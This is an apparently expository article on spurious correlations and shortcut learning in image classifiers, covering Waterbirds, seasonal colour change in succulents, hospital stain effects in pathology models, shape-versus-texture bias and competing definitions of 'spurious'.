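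Training a new final layer also has limits. Kirichenko and colleagues used images in which an object's shape suggests one class and its texture another. An ordinary ImageNet network classified by shape in 21.4% of its shape-or-texture decisions. Training a new final layer on images with altered textures raised this to 34.0%, but training the whole network on such images raised it to 81.4%.

The nursery could try the method with its existing photographs. It has 50 of each variety in front of the less usual background, enough for a balanced set of 200. It should keep these out of the first round of training, because Kirichenko and colleagues found that a new layer works considerably better when it is trained on photographs the network has not already fitted.

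### How much comes from pretraining

All these networks were pretrained on ImageNet, which has many classes of birds, including the albatross and the pelican. Izmailov and colleagues tested how much this pretraining contributed. They took a 50-layer network pretrained on ImageNet and trained only a final layer on balanced Waterbirds photographs. It reached 88.2% on the worst group, less than five points below the network that had also trained on the skewed set. They also tested a larger network pretrained on ImageNet22k, which is closely related to ImageNet21k and has many of the Waterbirds species as classes. It scored 94% without further training of the features and 94.3% with it.

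Without pretraining, a 50-layer network scored only about 56% on the worst group, even with a new final layer trained on balanced photographs. Supervised pretraining raised the score to about 94%, and three self-supervised methods raised it to between 85% and 89%. Waterbirds is therefore a case of underused features mainly because pretraining supplied them. Izmailov and colleagues advise against using the dataset as the main test of whether a training method learns good features.

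Pretraining is not always necessary for a network to learn the useful features, however. Kirichenko and colleagues trained 20-layer networks from scratch on images made of two halves. The top half showed a 0 or a 1, and the bottom half showed a harder pair, such as a 7 or a 9, a coat or a dress, or a car or a truck. When the top half always agreed with the label, the networks relied only on the top half and got 0% accuracy on images where the halves disagreed. A new final layer could still recover the digits and the clothes with high accuracy, but not the cars and trucks. When the top half disagreed with the label in 1% of the training images, a new final layer recovered the cars and trucks almost as well as a network trained on them alone.

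This seems to conflict with Hermann and Lampinen's experiments, in which a hard feature nearly vanished although it predicted the label well. Both results can hold, because whether a feature survives depends on how hard it is to compute and on how many exceptions the training data contain. Kirichenko and colleagues' new final layers used features that a network can learn from fairly ordinary shapes.

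### Entangled birds and backgrounds

Another repair would be to delete the background from the representation, much as Kauffmann and colleagues deleted CLIP's responses to text. This works best if separate numbers in the representation respond to the background and the bird. Suppose instead that the first number is the sum of a bird signal and a background signal, and the second is their difference, where each signal is +1 for water and −1 for land.

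| Photograph | First number | Second number | Sum of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on water | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Waterbird on land | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Landbird on water | 0 | −2 | −2 |
| Landbird on land | −2 | 0 | −2 |

If either number is deleted, a classifier can't tell one kind of waterbird photograph from one kind of landbird photograph. But adding the two numbers cancels the background. Researchers call such features *entangled*, and separating them requires finding the right combination among thousands of numbers.

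Darbinyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2023) attempted this in *Identifying and Disentangling Spurious Features in Pretrained Image Representations*. They knew which background each training photograph had, and they used outlines of the birds to rank the 2,048 numbers in a frozen ImageNet representation by how much more each responds to the bird than to its surroundings.

They also trained a *linear autoencoder*, which uses weighted sums to turn the list of numbers into a new code and then reconstruct the list from that code. One part of the code predicts the bird, another predicts the background, and a third holds the rest. To keep the first two parts from overlapping, they trained the autoencoder with all four groups equally represented. The table shows the worst-group accuracy of classifiers that then learnt from the usual skewed photographs.

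| Numbers the classifier receives | Worst group |
|---|---|
| All 2,048 | 60.2% |
| The 100 that respond most to the bird | 67.7% |
| The bird part of the new code | 78.7% |
| The 20 main directions of the bird part | 81.7% |

Deleting individual numbers helps a little, so the features are not completely mixed, but it does not help with DINOv2's representation. The autoencoder does much better, though some background evidently remains in the bird part, since keeping only that part's 20 main directions adds three points.

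Darbinyan and colleagues trained a classifier on photographs with evenly mixed backgrounds and got 82.9%, which they call an upper bound. The figure is probably limited by their training without any penalty on the weights, since Izmailov and colleagues used such a penalty and reached 88.2% with a frozen network of the same kind. So it may be easier to train a final layer that ignores the background than to remove the background first.

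### Yellow patches and human faces

The makers of Waterbirds planted the background as a cue, but networks may pick up other cues too. In *ModelDiff*, Shah, Park and colleagues (2022) compared 50-layer networks trained on Waterbirds from scratch with networks first pretrained on ImageNet, without deciding beforehand what to look for. They trained many networks on random subsets of the training photographs and estimated how much each training photograph affected the result for each test photograph. Two kinds of network that use different features should depend on different training photographs, so the researchers subtracted the influence common to both kinds and looked at the test photographs where the remainder was most distinctive.

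One such group was yellow landbirds for the networks trained from scratch, and landbirds with human faces in the background for the pretrained networks. To check whether yellow and faces affected the predictions, the team added a yellow square or a face to test photographs and measured how the probability of "landbird" changed.

| Addition | From scratch | Pretrained |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow square | +12 points | −4 points |
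| Human face | −1 point | +4 points |

Elsewhere the paper reports somewhat smaller effects, of 9 points for yellow and 3 for faces. Pretraining removed one misleading cue and introduced another, but it was still worthwhile because it raised average accuracy from 63.9% to 89.1% and the effect of a face is small. Pretrained networks also responded to people in the fish photographs.

Yellow is a less clear-cut case. A yellow bird is more likely to be a warbler than a gull, so the bird's own colour is reasonable evidence, but it is a mistake to count yellow anywhere in the picture. Networks trained from scratch relied more on yellow, which fits Singh and colleagues' results on flowers.

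### Generative classifiers and high learning rates

Retraining the final layer requires someone to know the misleading cue and label it in some photographs. Li and colleagues looked for a method that does not. An ordinary classifier learns the probability of a label given the photograph, and the background may be enough for that. A *generative classifier* learns the probability of the photograph given the label, and chooses

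$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_y \; p(x \mid y)\, p(y)$$

where $p(y)$ is how common the label is. The network therefore has to account for the whole picture, bird included. Li and colleagues used a *diffusion model*, a network that learns to remove random noise from images. To classify a photograph, the program adds noise to it many times and asks the model to predict the noise, first on the assumption that the picture shows a landbird and then that it shows a waterbird. The label with the smaller prediction error wins.

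All the networks in this comparison started from random weights. The ordinary classifier reached 88.8% on photographs like those in training and 32.2% on the worst group. The generative classifier, a diffusion model, reached 96.8% and 79.4%. Two methods that automatically look for the exceptions scored no more than 32.9% on the worst group. The diffusion model had about 15 times as many weights as the smallest ordinary network, but larger ordinary networks did no better. Izmailov and colleagues' network, also trained from random weights, reached only about 56% with a new final layer, so the diffusion model probably learnt features of the birds that ordinary training from scratch does not.

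It is still well below the 88.2% from an untouched ImageNet network with a balanced final layer, and Li and colleagues say that classifying photographs this way takes an impractical amount of computation. The advantage also depends on the data. In a simplified simulation with a misleading cue that was right 90% of the time, as in the nursery, a simple generative classifier almost ignored the cue after 16 examples, while an ordinary one needed thousands. When the researchers made the core feature four times as variable, the generative classifier did worse than the ordinary one. A generative classifier would therefore suit roses whose petals are always the same red better than roses that fade.

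In *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025) kept ordinary training and changed only the *learning rate*, which determines how far the weights move at each step. Raising it, up to the point where training becomes unstable, made networks rely less on misleading cues in several sets of artificial images. The researchers report similar results for Waterbirds with a pretrained transformer.

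Their explanation starts from the same imbalance as before. Large steps make the class scores grow quickly, so a network that follows the background becomes very confident, and its mistakes on the exceptions add heavily to the total error. Suppose the background decides every label and 5% of photographs are exceptions. If the two class scores differ by 1, the exceptions account for 18% of the total error. If they differ by 5, the exceptions account for 98%. The next steps then push the network strongly away from using the background, whereas small steps give it time to memorise the exceptions. In the experiments, networks did better when the exceptions had made up a larger share of the error at some point in training, which supports the explanation but doesn't prove it.

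A higher learning rate needs no extra compute or background labels, so it is worth trying first. However, it also made the networks separate the classes more sharply. Barsbey and colleagues count this as a benefit, but Kornblith and colleagues found that networks that separated ImageNet classes more sharply had features that transferred less well to new tasks.

### What pasted backgrounds can establish

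Sagawa and colleagues assigned the backgrounds themselves, so images of waterbirds on land and on water differ in little except the background. Natural photographs, like those of otters on land, seldom allow such a clean comparison. The Waterbirds dataset can therefore show that the background causes errors, and that a network can have good features of the bird and still classify by the background. But because the researchers chose the 95% match between bird and background, the dataset can't show how often this happens in ordinary photographs.

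The repair may also be harder in practice than it looks on Waterbirds, because the birds resemble ImageNet classes and the validation set splits each type of bird evenly between land and water backgrounds. Sagawa and colleagues point out that a validation set taken from the available training data would normally be as skewed as the rest of that data.

Results on unaltered photographs are mixed. Kirichenko and colleagues tested a new final layer on recognising blond hair in celebrity portraits, only 1% of which show blond men. It raised worst-group accuracy from 46.9% to 88.3%. On chest X-rays, where a drain inserted as treatment is a misleading sign of a collapsed lung, Izmailov and colleagues found that a new final layer often brought little improvement. They suggest that the original layer already weighted the features well. A new layer might also fail on the nursery's roses, but there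 the reason would be that the frozen network captures too little information about petal colour.

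## When colour is the misleading cue: changing plants and stained tissue

A classifier needs to use colour for the two roses, but to rely on it less for subjects whose colour changes over time or depends on how they were prepared for imaging.

### Succulents that change colour

*Concept Drift and Long-Tailed Distribution in Fine-Grained Visual Categorization* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduced CDLT, a collection of 11,195 photographs of 258 kinds of succulent plant. Photographers took the pictures in 38 Chinese cities over 47 months, and the team recorded the season of each. Many of these plants change colour with the seasons and then change back. Sometimes part of a plant changes colour permanently, and the plants also change shape as their leaves grow. Researchers call it *concept drift* when the relationship between appearance and label changes over time in this way.

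*Coping with Change* (Ye, Yu and colleagues, 2023) describes how colour misled a 50-layer network. Most of the training photographs of a plant labelled "Sed.rub.Redberry" showed green tops. The network recognised the plant in new photographs when the tops were green, and a heatmap of the regions behind its answer highlighted the right part of the plant. When the tops were red, it gave the wrong answer, and the heatmap highlighted mainly the background and irrelevant green leaves. These are a few selected photographs, and a heatmap doesn't show what the network responded to within a region. Experts avoid the mistake by looking at parts that change less, such as the leaf tips and stems that distinguish two kinds of *Pachyphyllum*.

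To measure the effect, the researchers trained networks on two sets of 5,091 photographs and tested them on the same 4,458 photographs from the whole year. One training set covers all the seasons. *Coping with Change* describes the other as 75% winter and spring photographs and 25% summer and autumn ones, while the paper that introduced CDLT describes it as coming from a single season. The two papers report nearly identical accuracies, so they probably used the same set.

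### Penalising cues that vary in reliability

The method in *Coping with Change*, IMS, tries to find features that predict the label equally well under different conditions. It first sorts the training photographs into five groups by their similarity in a network's representation, since nobody has labelled the conditions. It then minimises

$$L = \sum_e \left( R_e + \eta \left\| \nabla_g R_e(g\varphi)\big|_{g=1} \right\|^2 \right) + \beta H(\varphi)$$

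where $R_e$ is the error on group $e$ and $g$ is a number that multiplies all the class scores. The term with $\eta$ is large if making the scores slightly larger or smaller would reduce the error in a group. Suppose leaf colour predicts the kind of plant 95% of the time in one group and 60% in another. The first group needs confident scores and the second needs cautious ones, so a network that uses only colour can't satisfy both. Leaf shape that is equally reliable in both groups avoids the penalty. The last term limits $H$, the amount of information in the representation, to discourage the network from keeping details it doesn't need.

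The table compares IMS with other methods. IRM uses the penalty on unequal groups without limiting information, and NTS-Net and PMG are earlier methods for fine-grained tasks.

| Network and method | All seasons | Skewed seasons | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer, ordinary | 76.0% | 68.4% | 7.6 |
| Vision transformer, IRM | 77.0% | 69.3% | 7.7 |
| Vision transformer, IMS | 77.9% | 70.8% | 7.1 |
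| ResNet-50, NTS-Net | 74.3% | 69.0% | 5.3 |
| ResNet-50, PMG | 70.2% | 68.4% | 1.8 |
| ResNet-50, IMS | 72.7% | 69.6% | 3.1 |

IMS is the most accurate method with skewed seasons for both types of network. But with the transformer it reduces the drop by only half a point, so most of its gain is a general improvement rather than resistance to seasonal change. A control experiment on bird photographs supports this. With five groups, IRM scored between 90.6% and 91.3%, depending on how many photographs the network processed at a time. Assigning photographs to groups at random gave 90.9%, although random groups should not differ in how reliable any cue is.

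Ye and colleagues also skewed the Oxford flowers so that most training photographs showed one flower colour or stage of growth. Accuracy fell from 96.8% to 82.9% for NTS-Net and from 96.2% to 86.1% for IMS with the same type of network, but only from 99.3% to 98.6% for an ordinary transformer. The flowers, which are easier to tell apart than the succulents, evidently have enough other features for the transformer to use.

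None of these methods used the recorded season. The paper that introduced CDLT suggests giving the season to the classifier in future work. If a plant turns red every autumn, its colour may be good evidence when the classifier is also given the season.

### Why the colour of tissue depends on the hospital

A thin slice of tissue is almost transparent, so laboratories stain it before putting it under a microscope. The usual dyes are haematoxylin, which turns cell nuclei blue or purple, and eosin, which turns most of the surrounding material pink. Pathologists diagnose cancer partly from the number, size and shape of the nuclei.

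The shades vary between hospitals for reasons unrelated to disease. Howard, Dolezal and colleagues (2021) explain in *The impact of site-specific digital histology signatures on deep learning model accuracy* that they depend on the recipe of the dye and how long the laboratory applies it. Freezing the tissue leaves different marks from preserving it in formalin and wax. Scanners also differ in calibration and resolution, and digital compression can leave traces. If a hospital with dark purple slides treats mostly advanced cancers, a network can learn to predict advanced cancer from dark purple, much as the nursery's classifier learnt to predict red roses from brick.

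Howard and colleagues examined The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), a public collection of over 20,000 slides from many hospitals. For six types of cancer, they trained networks to identify which hospital a slide came from. They measured performance with AUROC, the probability that a network gives a random slide from a hospital a higher score for that hospital than a random slide from elsewhere. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The networks scored between 0.964 and 0.998, averaged over the hospitals. Clinical facts about the patients, such as age and tumour stage, predicted the hospital with an average AUROC of only 0.623, so differences between patients probably explain little of the networks' performance.

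Training a network to recognise cancer may even strengthen the hospital signal. *Biased data, biased AI* compares two networks of the same design on 8,579 TCGA slides from more than 140 institutions. Features from the network trained on non-medical objects identified the institution with 70% accuracy, compared with over 86% for features from the network trained to recognise cancer types in TCGA. The second network may have learnt differences between hospitals because they helped to predict the cancer type, or it may simply have learnt to represent tissue in more detail.

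### What colour normalisation leaves behind

*Stain normalisation* adjusts slides to a common appearance. A simple form gives every slide the same average and spread in each colour channel:

$$c' = \frac{c - \mu}{\sigma}\,\sigma_0 + \mu_0$$

Here $c$ is a pixel's value, $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the slide's mean and standard deviation, and $\mu_0$ and $\sigma_0$ are those of a reference slide.

Howard and colleagues tried several kinds of normalisation, including conversion to greyscale. The average AUROC for identifying the hospital stayed above 0.85 for all six cancers with every kind, though greyscale reduced it most. Normalisation made average colours more alike but hardly changed measures of texture, such as how often neighbouring pixels have similar brightness. These measures also differ between hospitals.

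To separate staining from biology, the researchers took slides from a single hospital and artificially changed the stain on some of them. A network identified the altered slides perfectly in colour and still had an AUROC of 0.934 after conversion to grey, since too strong a dye also darkens a grey image.

### Testing on hospitals the network has not seen

A network that can identify the hospital doesn't necessarily use that information to predict disease. Howard and colleagues checked this by training networks to predict 58 characteristics of patients and tumours, using two ways of dividing the slides into training and test sets. The usual way allowed slides from the same hospital in both sets, while the stricter way kept all of a hospital's slides in one set. The table gives some of the AUROCs.

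| Characteristic | Shared hospitals | Separate hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Genetic ancestry, breast cancer | 0.798 | 0.507 |
| Fusion of the *ALK* gene, lung adenocarcinoma | 0.637 | 0.417 |
| No progression within three years, squamous lung cancer | 0.589 | 0.485 |
| Mucinous type, colorectal cancer | 0.788 | 0.712 |

Of the 56 characteristics that seemed predictable in the usual design, 20 were no longer detectable when the training and test images came from different hospitals. Normalisation or random colour changes in training reduced the share that disappeared from 36% to between 17.5% and 27%. Characteristics that pathologists can see in the tissue, such as the grade of head and neck tumours, were mostly as easy to predict in both designs.

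The drop can have causes other than stain. Some of the gene changes are rare, so chance affects their results, and a real link between tissue and outcome may exist only among one hospital's patients. Whatever the cause, the usual design overestimates how well the network would work at a new hospital. That design can also be unfair to patients. The University of Chicago was the only hospital whose breast cancer slides came mostly from patients of African ancestry, and networks trained in the usual way more often wrongly assigned that ancestry to its other patients. That comparison included only 20 patients, three of them of European ancestry.

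### Large pathology models

Many researchers now start from *pathology foundation models*, networks pretrained on large collections of tissue images for reuse in other tasks. De Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, tested ten of them on 2,000 small images of tissue from five types of cancer and five medical centres. For each image, they found the 50 most similar images in the representation and calculated a *robustness index*:

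$$R_{50} = \frac{\text{neighbours with the same cancer type}}{\text{neighbours from the same centre}}$$

If an average image has 30 neighbours with the same cancer type and 40 from the same centre, the index is 0.75. A neighbour can count in both numbers. Virchow2 was the only model to score above 1, with 1.2. The table gives the results for four other models, along with the accuracy of linear probes.

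| Model | Robustness index | Cancer type | Medical centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phikon-v2 | 0.74 | 83.0% | 99.3% |
| Phikon | 0.84 | 82.9% | 98.7% |
| UNI | 0.88 | 71.3% | 95.6% |
| UNI2-h | 0.93 | 75.4% | 96.0% |

In all four models, probes identify the medical centre more accurately than the cancer type. The two models with the lowest index in the table also identify cancer type most accurately, and de Jong and colleagues ask whether some of that accuracy comes from features of the centre. The same centres appeared in training and testing, so the accuracy might not carry over to new ones.

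The index compares two signals without measuring how strong either one is. In this set of images, a representation with no information about cancer or centre would also score about 1, since 21% of random neighbours would match on each. The pattern of errors is more convincing evidence. De Jong and colleagues took breast and colon images that a nearest-neighbour classifier had mislabelled and traced the neighbours responsible. For Phikon-v2, more than 95% of the closest of these neighbours came from the same centre as the image, compared with the fifth expected by chance.

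A larger benchmark, PathoROB, covers 28 biological classes and 34 medical centres, according to *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026). In its first results, as summarised in *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), Kömen and colleagues found that none of the 20 models was fully robust. Scores ranged from 0.463 to 0.877, but they are not directly comparable with de Jong's because the test images differ. Normalising the stain and also correcting the representation for differences between centres did not remove the loss of accuracy across centres. *A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* (2026) tested 20 models with a different measure and ranked them in nearly the same order on three benchmarks, so the differences between models are not specific to one dataset.

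It's less clear that larger models are more robust. Kömen and colleagues found a correlation of 0.69 between robustness and the amount of training data. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Brittle*, Yajnik, Asif and Minhas (2026) applied eleven realistic changes to the images and found that twelve pathology models were more robust than older convolutional networks, but medium-sized models did at least as well as larger ones. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) cites a study of identical slides on different scanners in which neither model size nor the scale of pretraining reliably predicted robustness. In that study, the models' ranking of cases stayed largely stable between scanners, but their predicted probabilities shifted. A hospital that acts only above a fixed probability could therefore treat the same patient differently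 after buying a new scanner.

### Why removing colour is a poor repair

Converting slides to grey hides part of the hospital's signature, but it also removes the difference in hue between nuclei and their surroundings. Howard and colleagues warn that this probably discards useful biological information. Normalisation can discard some too. In an invented example, nuclei have a darkness of 0.8 and everything else 0.3. Nuclei cover 40% of one slide and 10% of another, so the slides average 0.50 and 0.35. Shifting both averages to 0.425 changes the nuclei to 0.725 in the first slide and 0.875 in the second, so identical nuclei now look different. The difference in average darkness came from the tissue, but the correction removed it as if it came from staining.

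A more selective fix is to train on the same tissue under different conditions. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* proposes SPECTRA, which matches images of the same spot from several scanners and stains, and adjusts a model by adding a small number of weights. SimCLR also matches different versions of an image, but it creates them artificially, whereas SPECTRA uses real differences in staining and scanning. Both images in a pair show the same nuclei, so the model can learn to ignore the change in stain and still distinguish nuclei from their surroundings. This training can't teach it to ignore differences that the pairs don't contain, such as those caused by an unfamiliar laboratory's method of freezing tissue.

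### Removing one kind of feature at a time

How much a network relies on colour, shape or texture depends on the kind of image. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, measured this by weakening one kind of feature in the test images and recording how much accuracy remained. They removed colour by converting the images to greyscale. They weakened texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but keeps strong edges, and disrupted shape by cutting each image into a grid of squares and shuffling them. A three-by-three grid mainly breaks up the overall outline, and a six-by-six grid also breaks up smaller parts.

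The title responds to a 2019 claim by Geirhos and colleagues. They combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a boat's outline with a chair's texture, and found that convolutional networks trained on ImageNet usually classified the images by texture, while people classified them by shape. Burgert and colleagues object that the added textures also contained colours and pieces of outline, and that they covered the background as well as the object. People answered by clicking icons showing silhouettes, which may have steered them towards shape. A forced choice also shows only which cue a network follows when two conflict, and doesn't measure how much it depends on either one in a normal photograph.

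For their own comparison, they showed 800 images from 16 everyday categories to a range of networks and to 20 people, who saw each image for a fifth of a second. The table gives the share of the original accuracy that remained.

| | Outline disrupted | Small parts disrupted | Texture weakened | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
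| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| Vision transformer | 93% | 64% | 92% | 98% |
| CLIP | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

The ResNet-50 with basic training depends most on the shapes of small parts. Modern training more than doubles the performance it retains when those shapes are disrupted, so this dependence is not inherent to convolutional networks. CLIP's results are the closest to people's.

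I don't think this fully refutes the earlier claim. The filter left about half of the texture by the researchers' measures, while shuffling with the finer grid left less than a fifth of the shape, so the two tests were not equally severe. Shuffling also adds artificial edges. When Burgert and colleagues drew only the edges from an eight-by-eight grid onto intact images, the basic ResNet-50's relative accuracy fell to 54%, compared with 7% after full shuffling, so the edges explain only part of the loss. That network lost 20% of its accuracy when texture was weakened, while people lost only 2%. This fits the view that such networks rely on texture more than people do, but the stronger claim that they mainly use texture looks doubtful.

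### Everyday, medical and satellite images

Burgert and colleagues then applied the same changes to five collections of each kind of image, using ResNet-50 throughout. Because the collections differ in difficulty, they rescaled the accuracies:

$$\text{relative accuracy} = \frac{A_{\text{changed}} - A_{\text{chance}}}{A_{\text{original}} - A_{\text{chance}}}$$

A value of 1 means no loss and 0 means no better than guessing. They reported the results mainly as curves, which show the following pattern.

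| Images | Shape disrupted | Texture weakened | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday | Largest loss | Very small loss | Small loss |
| Medical | Smaller loss than everyday | Varies by collection | Large loss in most |
| Satellite | Smaller loss than everyday | Large loss in all five | Clear loss |

Fields and housing estates have characteristic surface patterns but no fixed outline, which may explain why networks that classify satellite images depend on texture. Among the medical collections, the tissue and blood cell networks also lost some accuracy without texture, while those for skin and retinas lost little. Chest X-rays are already grey, so removing colour has no effect on them.

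On the original medical images, the tissue network reached 99.8% accuracy, but the retina network averaged only 44% across its classes. The retina network's drops in accuracy are therefore weaker evidence of which features its task needs. The test also can't show whether the tissue network used colour to find nuclei or to recognise a laboratory's stain, since removing colour takes away both cues.

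Part of the contrast in the table may come from pretraining. The everyday networks, except the one trained on ImageNet itself, were pretrained on ImageNet, while the medical and satellite networks started from random weights. Everyday networks trained from scratch were more sensitive to losing colour and texture. The Oxford flowers network trained this way kept comparatively high accuracy even when shuffling badly disrupted shape, which fits colour's usefulness for identifying flowers. When Burgert and colleagues pretrained the satellite networks on ImageNet, the performance loss from removing colour or texture shrank by up to 20%, and the loss from disrupting shape grew by up to 7%. The order of importance stayed broadly the same in both domains, although for tissue images pretraining increased the loss from weakening texture.

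## What counts as a failure: the cases compared

A classifier that relies on a laboratory's stain and one that cannot tell two roses apart both give wrong answers, but the causes and remedies differ. In the table, "underused" describes any feature that is present but given too little weight.

| Case | Cue needed | Cue used | Needed feature | Revealed by | Repaired by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two roses (invented) | Petal colour | Wall or hedge | Missing or underused | Accuracy for each group | New final layer, or fine-tuning if colour is missing |
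| Oxford flowers, trained from scratch | Shape and texture, when colours change | Colour | Weak | Grey and recoloured photographs | Pretraining, colour jitter |
| Broad labels | Differences within a class | Features the class shares | Weak to nearly missing | Linear probe, nearest neighbours | Instance loss, closer labels |
| Pretraining with colour jitter | Hue | Shape and texture | Weak | Probe for swapped channels | Predicting the colour change, milder jitter |
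| Chatbots naming flowers | Details of the flower | Unclear | Underused | Comparison with the model's own encoder | Captioned photographs, better language model |
| ImageNet fish | The fish | The angler | Underused | BiLRP, photographs with people | Not tried |
| ImageNet trucks | The truck | A logo | Underused | Inserting the logo | Deleting responses to text |
| Waterbirds | The bird | Background | Underused | Mismatched and grey backgrounds | New final layer |
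| Succulents | Leaf tips and stems | Seasonal colour | Unclear | Skewed seasons | Partly, by penalising unreliable cues |
| Stained tissue | Nuclei and their surroundings | Stain and other hospital traces | Unclear | Testing on separate hospitals | Partly, by colour changes in training |

Researchers tended to find the needed feature weak or missing when they looked for it with a probe, and underused when they looked for a misleading cue. This partly reflects their choice of tests. The jitter experiments contained no planted background, and the succulent and tissue studies did not measure how much of the needed feature a probe could read from balanced images. The Waterbirds studies tested for both problems. The two can also occur together, as in Hermann and Lampinen's lists of digits, where an easy cue left the better one barely learnt. Both problems could affect the two roses, but none of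 these experiments tested for that combination on real flowers.

A repair that worked in one row may not work in another. In *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024) found that the standard tests for such repairs give substantially different results, and that the best methods on one test can do poorly on another. They recommend choosing a method by its results on the test most similar to the task. Waterbirds may be a poor match for the nursery, although its backgrounds make it look similar, because the pretrained networks in those tests already had good bird features.

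### Four meanings of "spurious"

The table takes for granted which cue is the right one. In statistics, a correlation is spurious if it is not causal, for instance because it arose by chance or because a third factor produced both things. Researchers who study classifiers seldom use the word this way. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, examined 287 papers and found only 12 that relied on causality. In 126 papers the objection was that a cue does not carry over to new data, in 104 that it is irrelevant to the task, in 80 that it does harm, and in 53 that a person would not use it. (Some papers gave several reasons.)

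Four definitions give different verdicts on the cues in the rose, bird and tissue cases.

| A cue is spurious if it is | Rose colour | Bird background | Tissue stain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not part of the object | Not spurious | Spurious | Unclear |
| Not a cause of the label | Arguable | Spurious | Spurious |
| Predictive in training but not in use | Not spurious if petals keep their colour | Depends on where the birds are | Depends on the hospital |
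| Not what the user intended | Not spurious for the nursery | Spurious for naming birds | Spurious for diagnosis |

It is easy to decide whether a cue is part of the object when a bird is pasted onto a forest, but harder with a stain, which colours the tissue but was never in the patient. The answer can also depend on the list of labels. Bell and Wang discuss an ImageNet photograph of an angler holding a tench. ImageNet has classes for "tench" and "scuba diver" but none for "angler", so the person counts as irrelevant. If ImageNet had an "angler" class, the person's pixels would be core features.

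Under the causal definition, a cue is spurious if changing it would not change the label. Staining a slide differently does not alter the cancer, and moving a gull to a bamboo forest does not make it a landbird. Painting a red rose yellow does not change its variety either, so on a strict reading petal colour is spurious too. But the plant's genes determine both colour and variety, and a mutation that changes the pigment can produce a new variety, as it did with Neptune King and Queen. Whether petal colour is spurious therefore depends on how the colour is changed.

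The strict reading would also rule out the shape of cell nuclei, because cancer changes that shape but isn't caused by it. In Bell and Wang's example of a useful correlation that isn't causal, a bright night helps to predict the tide because the phase of the moon affects both. I don't think a definition that excludes such evidence can work for photographs, because most of what a photograph shows of a disease or a plant variety is an effect.

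The third definition depends on where people use the classifier. Stain may keep predicting the diagnosis at the hospitals in the training set but fail at a new one, as it probably did for some of the 20 characteristics that Howard and colleagues could no longer detect across hospitals. Bell and Wang point out that researchers rarely specify which new conditions a cue must work under, and no cue works under all of them. Even petal colour would fail under a lamp that gives off only yellow light.

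### Intended and unintended rules

The fourth definition is close to the one in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020), which calls a rule a *shortcut* if it works on new images from the same source as the training images but fails on systematically different ones, where the intended rule still works. In the paper's example, a small network learnt to tell drawings of stars from drawings of moons. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new drawings with this arrangement, but when the researchers moved the shapes, it did no better than guessing.

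At least three rules fit those training drawings: shape, position, and the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. The drawings don't show which rule the designer wants. Geirhos and colleagues accept that the intended rule is "in the eye of the beholder", though people often have clear expectations. A florist counting roses of every colour would want a classifier to ignore colour, which the nursery needs it to use.

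I think the user's intention has to come first because it determines what the label means. The third definition can then help decide how widely a cue must hold, if the user also states where the classifier will be used. Bell and Wang similarly treat spuriousness as a relation between the data and the researcher's expectations.

In *Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models*, Chen, Weissl and Stocco (2026) describe a test that changes one feature at a time. A feature is relevant to a task if changing it alone can change the correct label. It is spurious if changing it never changes the correct label but can move the classifier's score by more than a set amount. Petal colour is therefore relevant to the label for a rose's variety but not to the label "rose". The test can also detect a relevant feature that the classifier ignores. If turning the petals yellow changes the variety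 but not the score, the classifier does not use petal colour.

Other definitions compare two cues. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) calls a feature a shortcut only relative to another feature, and tests this on images in which the two conflict. The wall is a shortcut relative to petal colour if the classifier goes by the background instead of the colour when given an image of a red rose in front of a hedge. This test shows which cue the classifier uses when the two conflict, but not whether the network also recorded the other one.

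*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) separates how well a feature predicts the label from how *available* it is, meaning how readily a network picks it up. It compares networks with the statistically best classifier, and reports that deep networks relied on readily available features more than the statistics justified. Suppose that petal colour is right 95% of the time because some roses fade, the background is right 90% of the time, and their errors are independent. When they disagree, colour is right with probability

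$$\frac{0.95 \times 0.10}{0.95 \times 0.10 + 0.05 \times 0.90} \approx 0.68$$

The best classifier for these photographs follows the colour but adjusts its confidence using the background, which the nursery considers irrelevant. A classifier that follows the background when it conflicts with the colour makes a mistake even by the standard of its own training data.

### When the usual test cannot choose between rules

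Sometimes a classifier must use the wrong cue to be as accurate as possible on its training data. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls this a *structural* failure. Its example is a skin lesion classifier that relied on the ink doctors had used to mark suspicious lesions. The ink may reflect things the doctors knew that the photographs do not show, so ignoring it would lower accuracy on those photographs. But the ink would be absent if the classifier were used before a doctor had examined the patient.

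In other cases, several rules do equally well on the training data and the usual test, and which one a network learns depends on chance. D'Amour and colleagues call such training *underspecified*. They trained 50 copies of a 50-layer network on ImageNet, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting weights, among other things. Accuracy on ordinary photographs was about 75.9%, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 points across the networks. On heavily pixelated photographs it averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, and a network's score on ordinary photographs poorly predicted its score on altered ones.

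The distinction affects the remedy. If a hospital's stain carries information about its patients that the tissue does not show, relying on the stain is a structural failure, and correcting it can lower accuracy on the usual test. If all the nursery's red roses stood in front of brick and all its yellow ones in front of a hedge, classifying them by colour or by background would score 100%. The nursery could require the colour rule without losing any accuracy, but it would need photographs with other backgrounds to check that the classifier had learned that rule.

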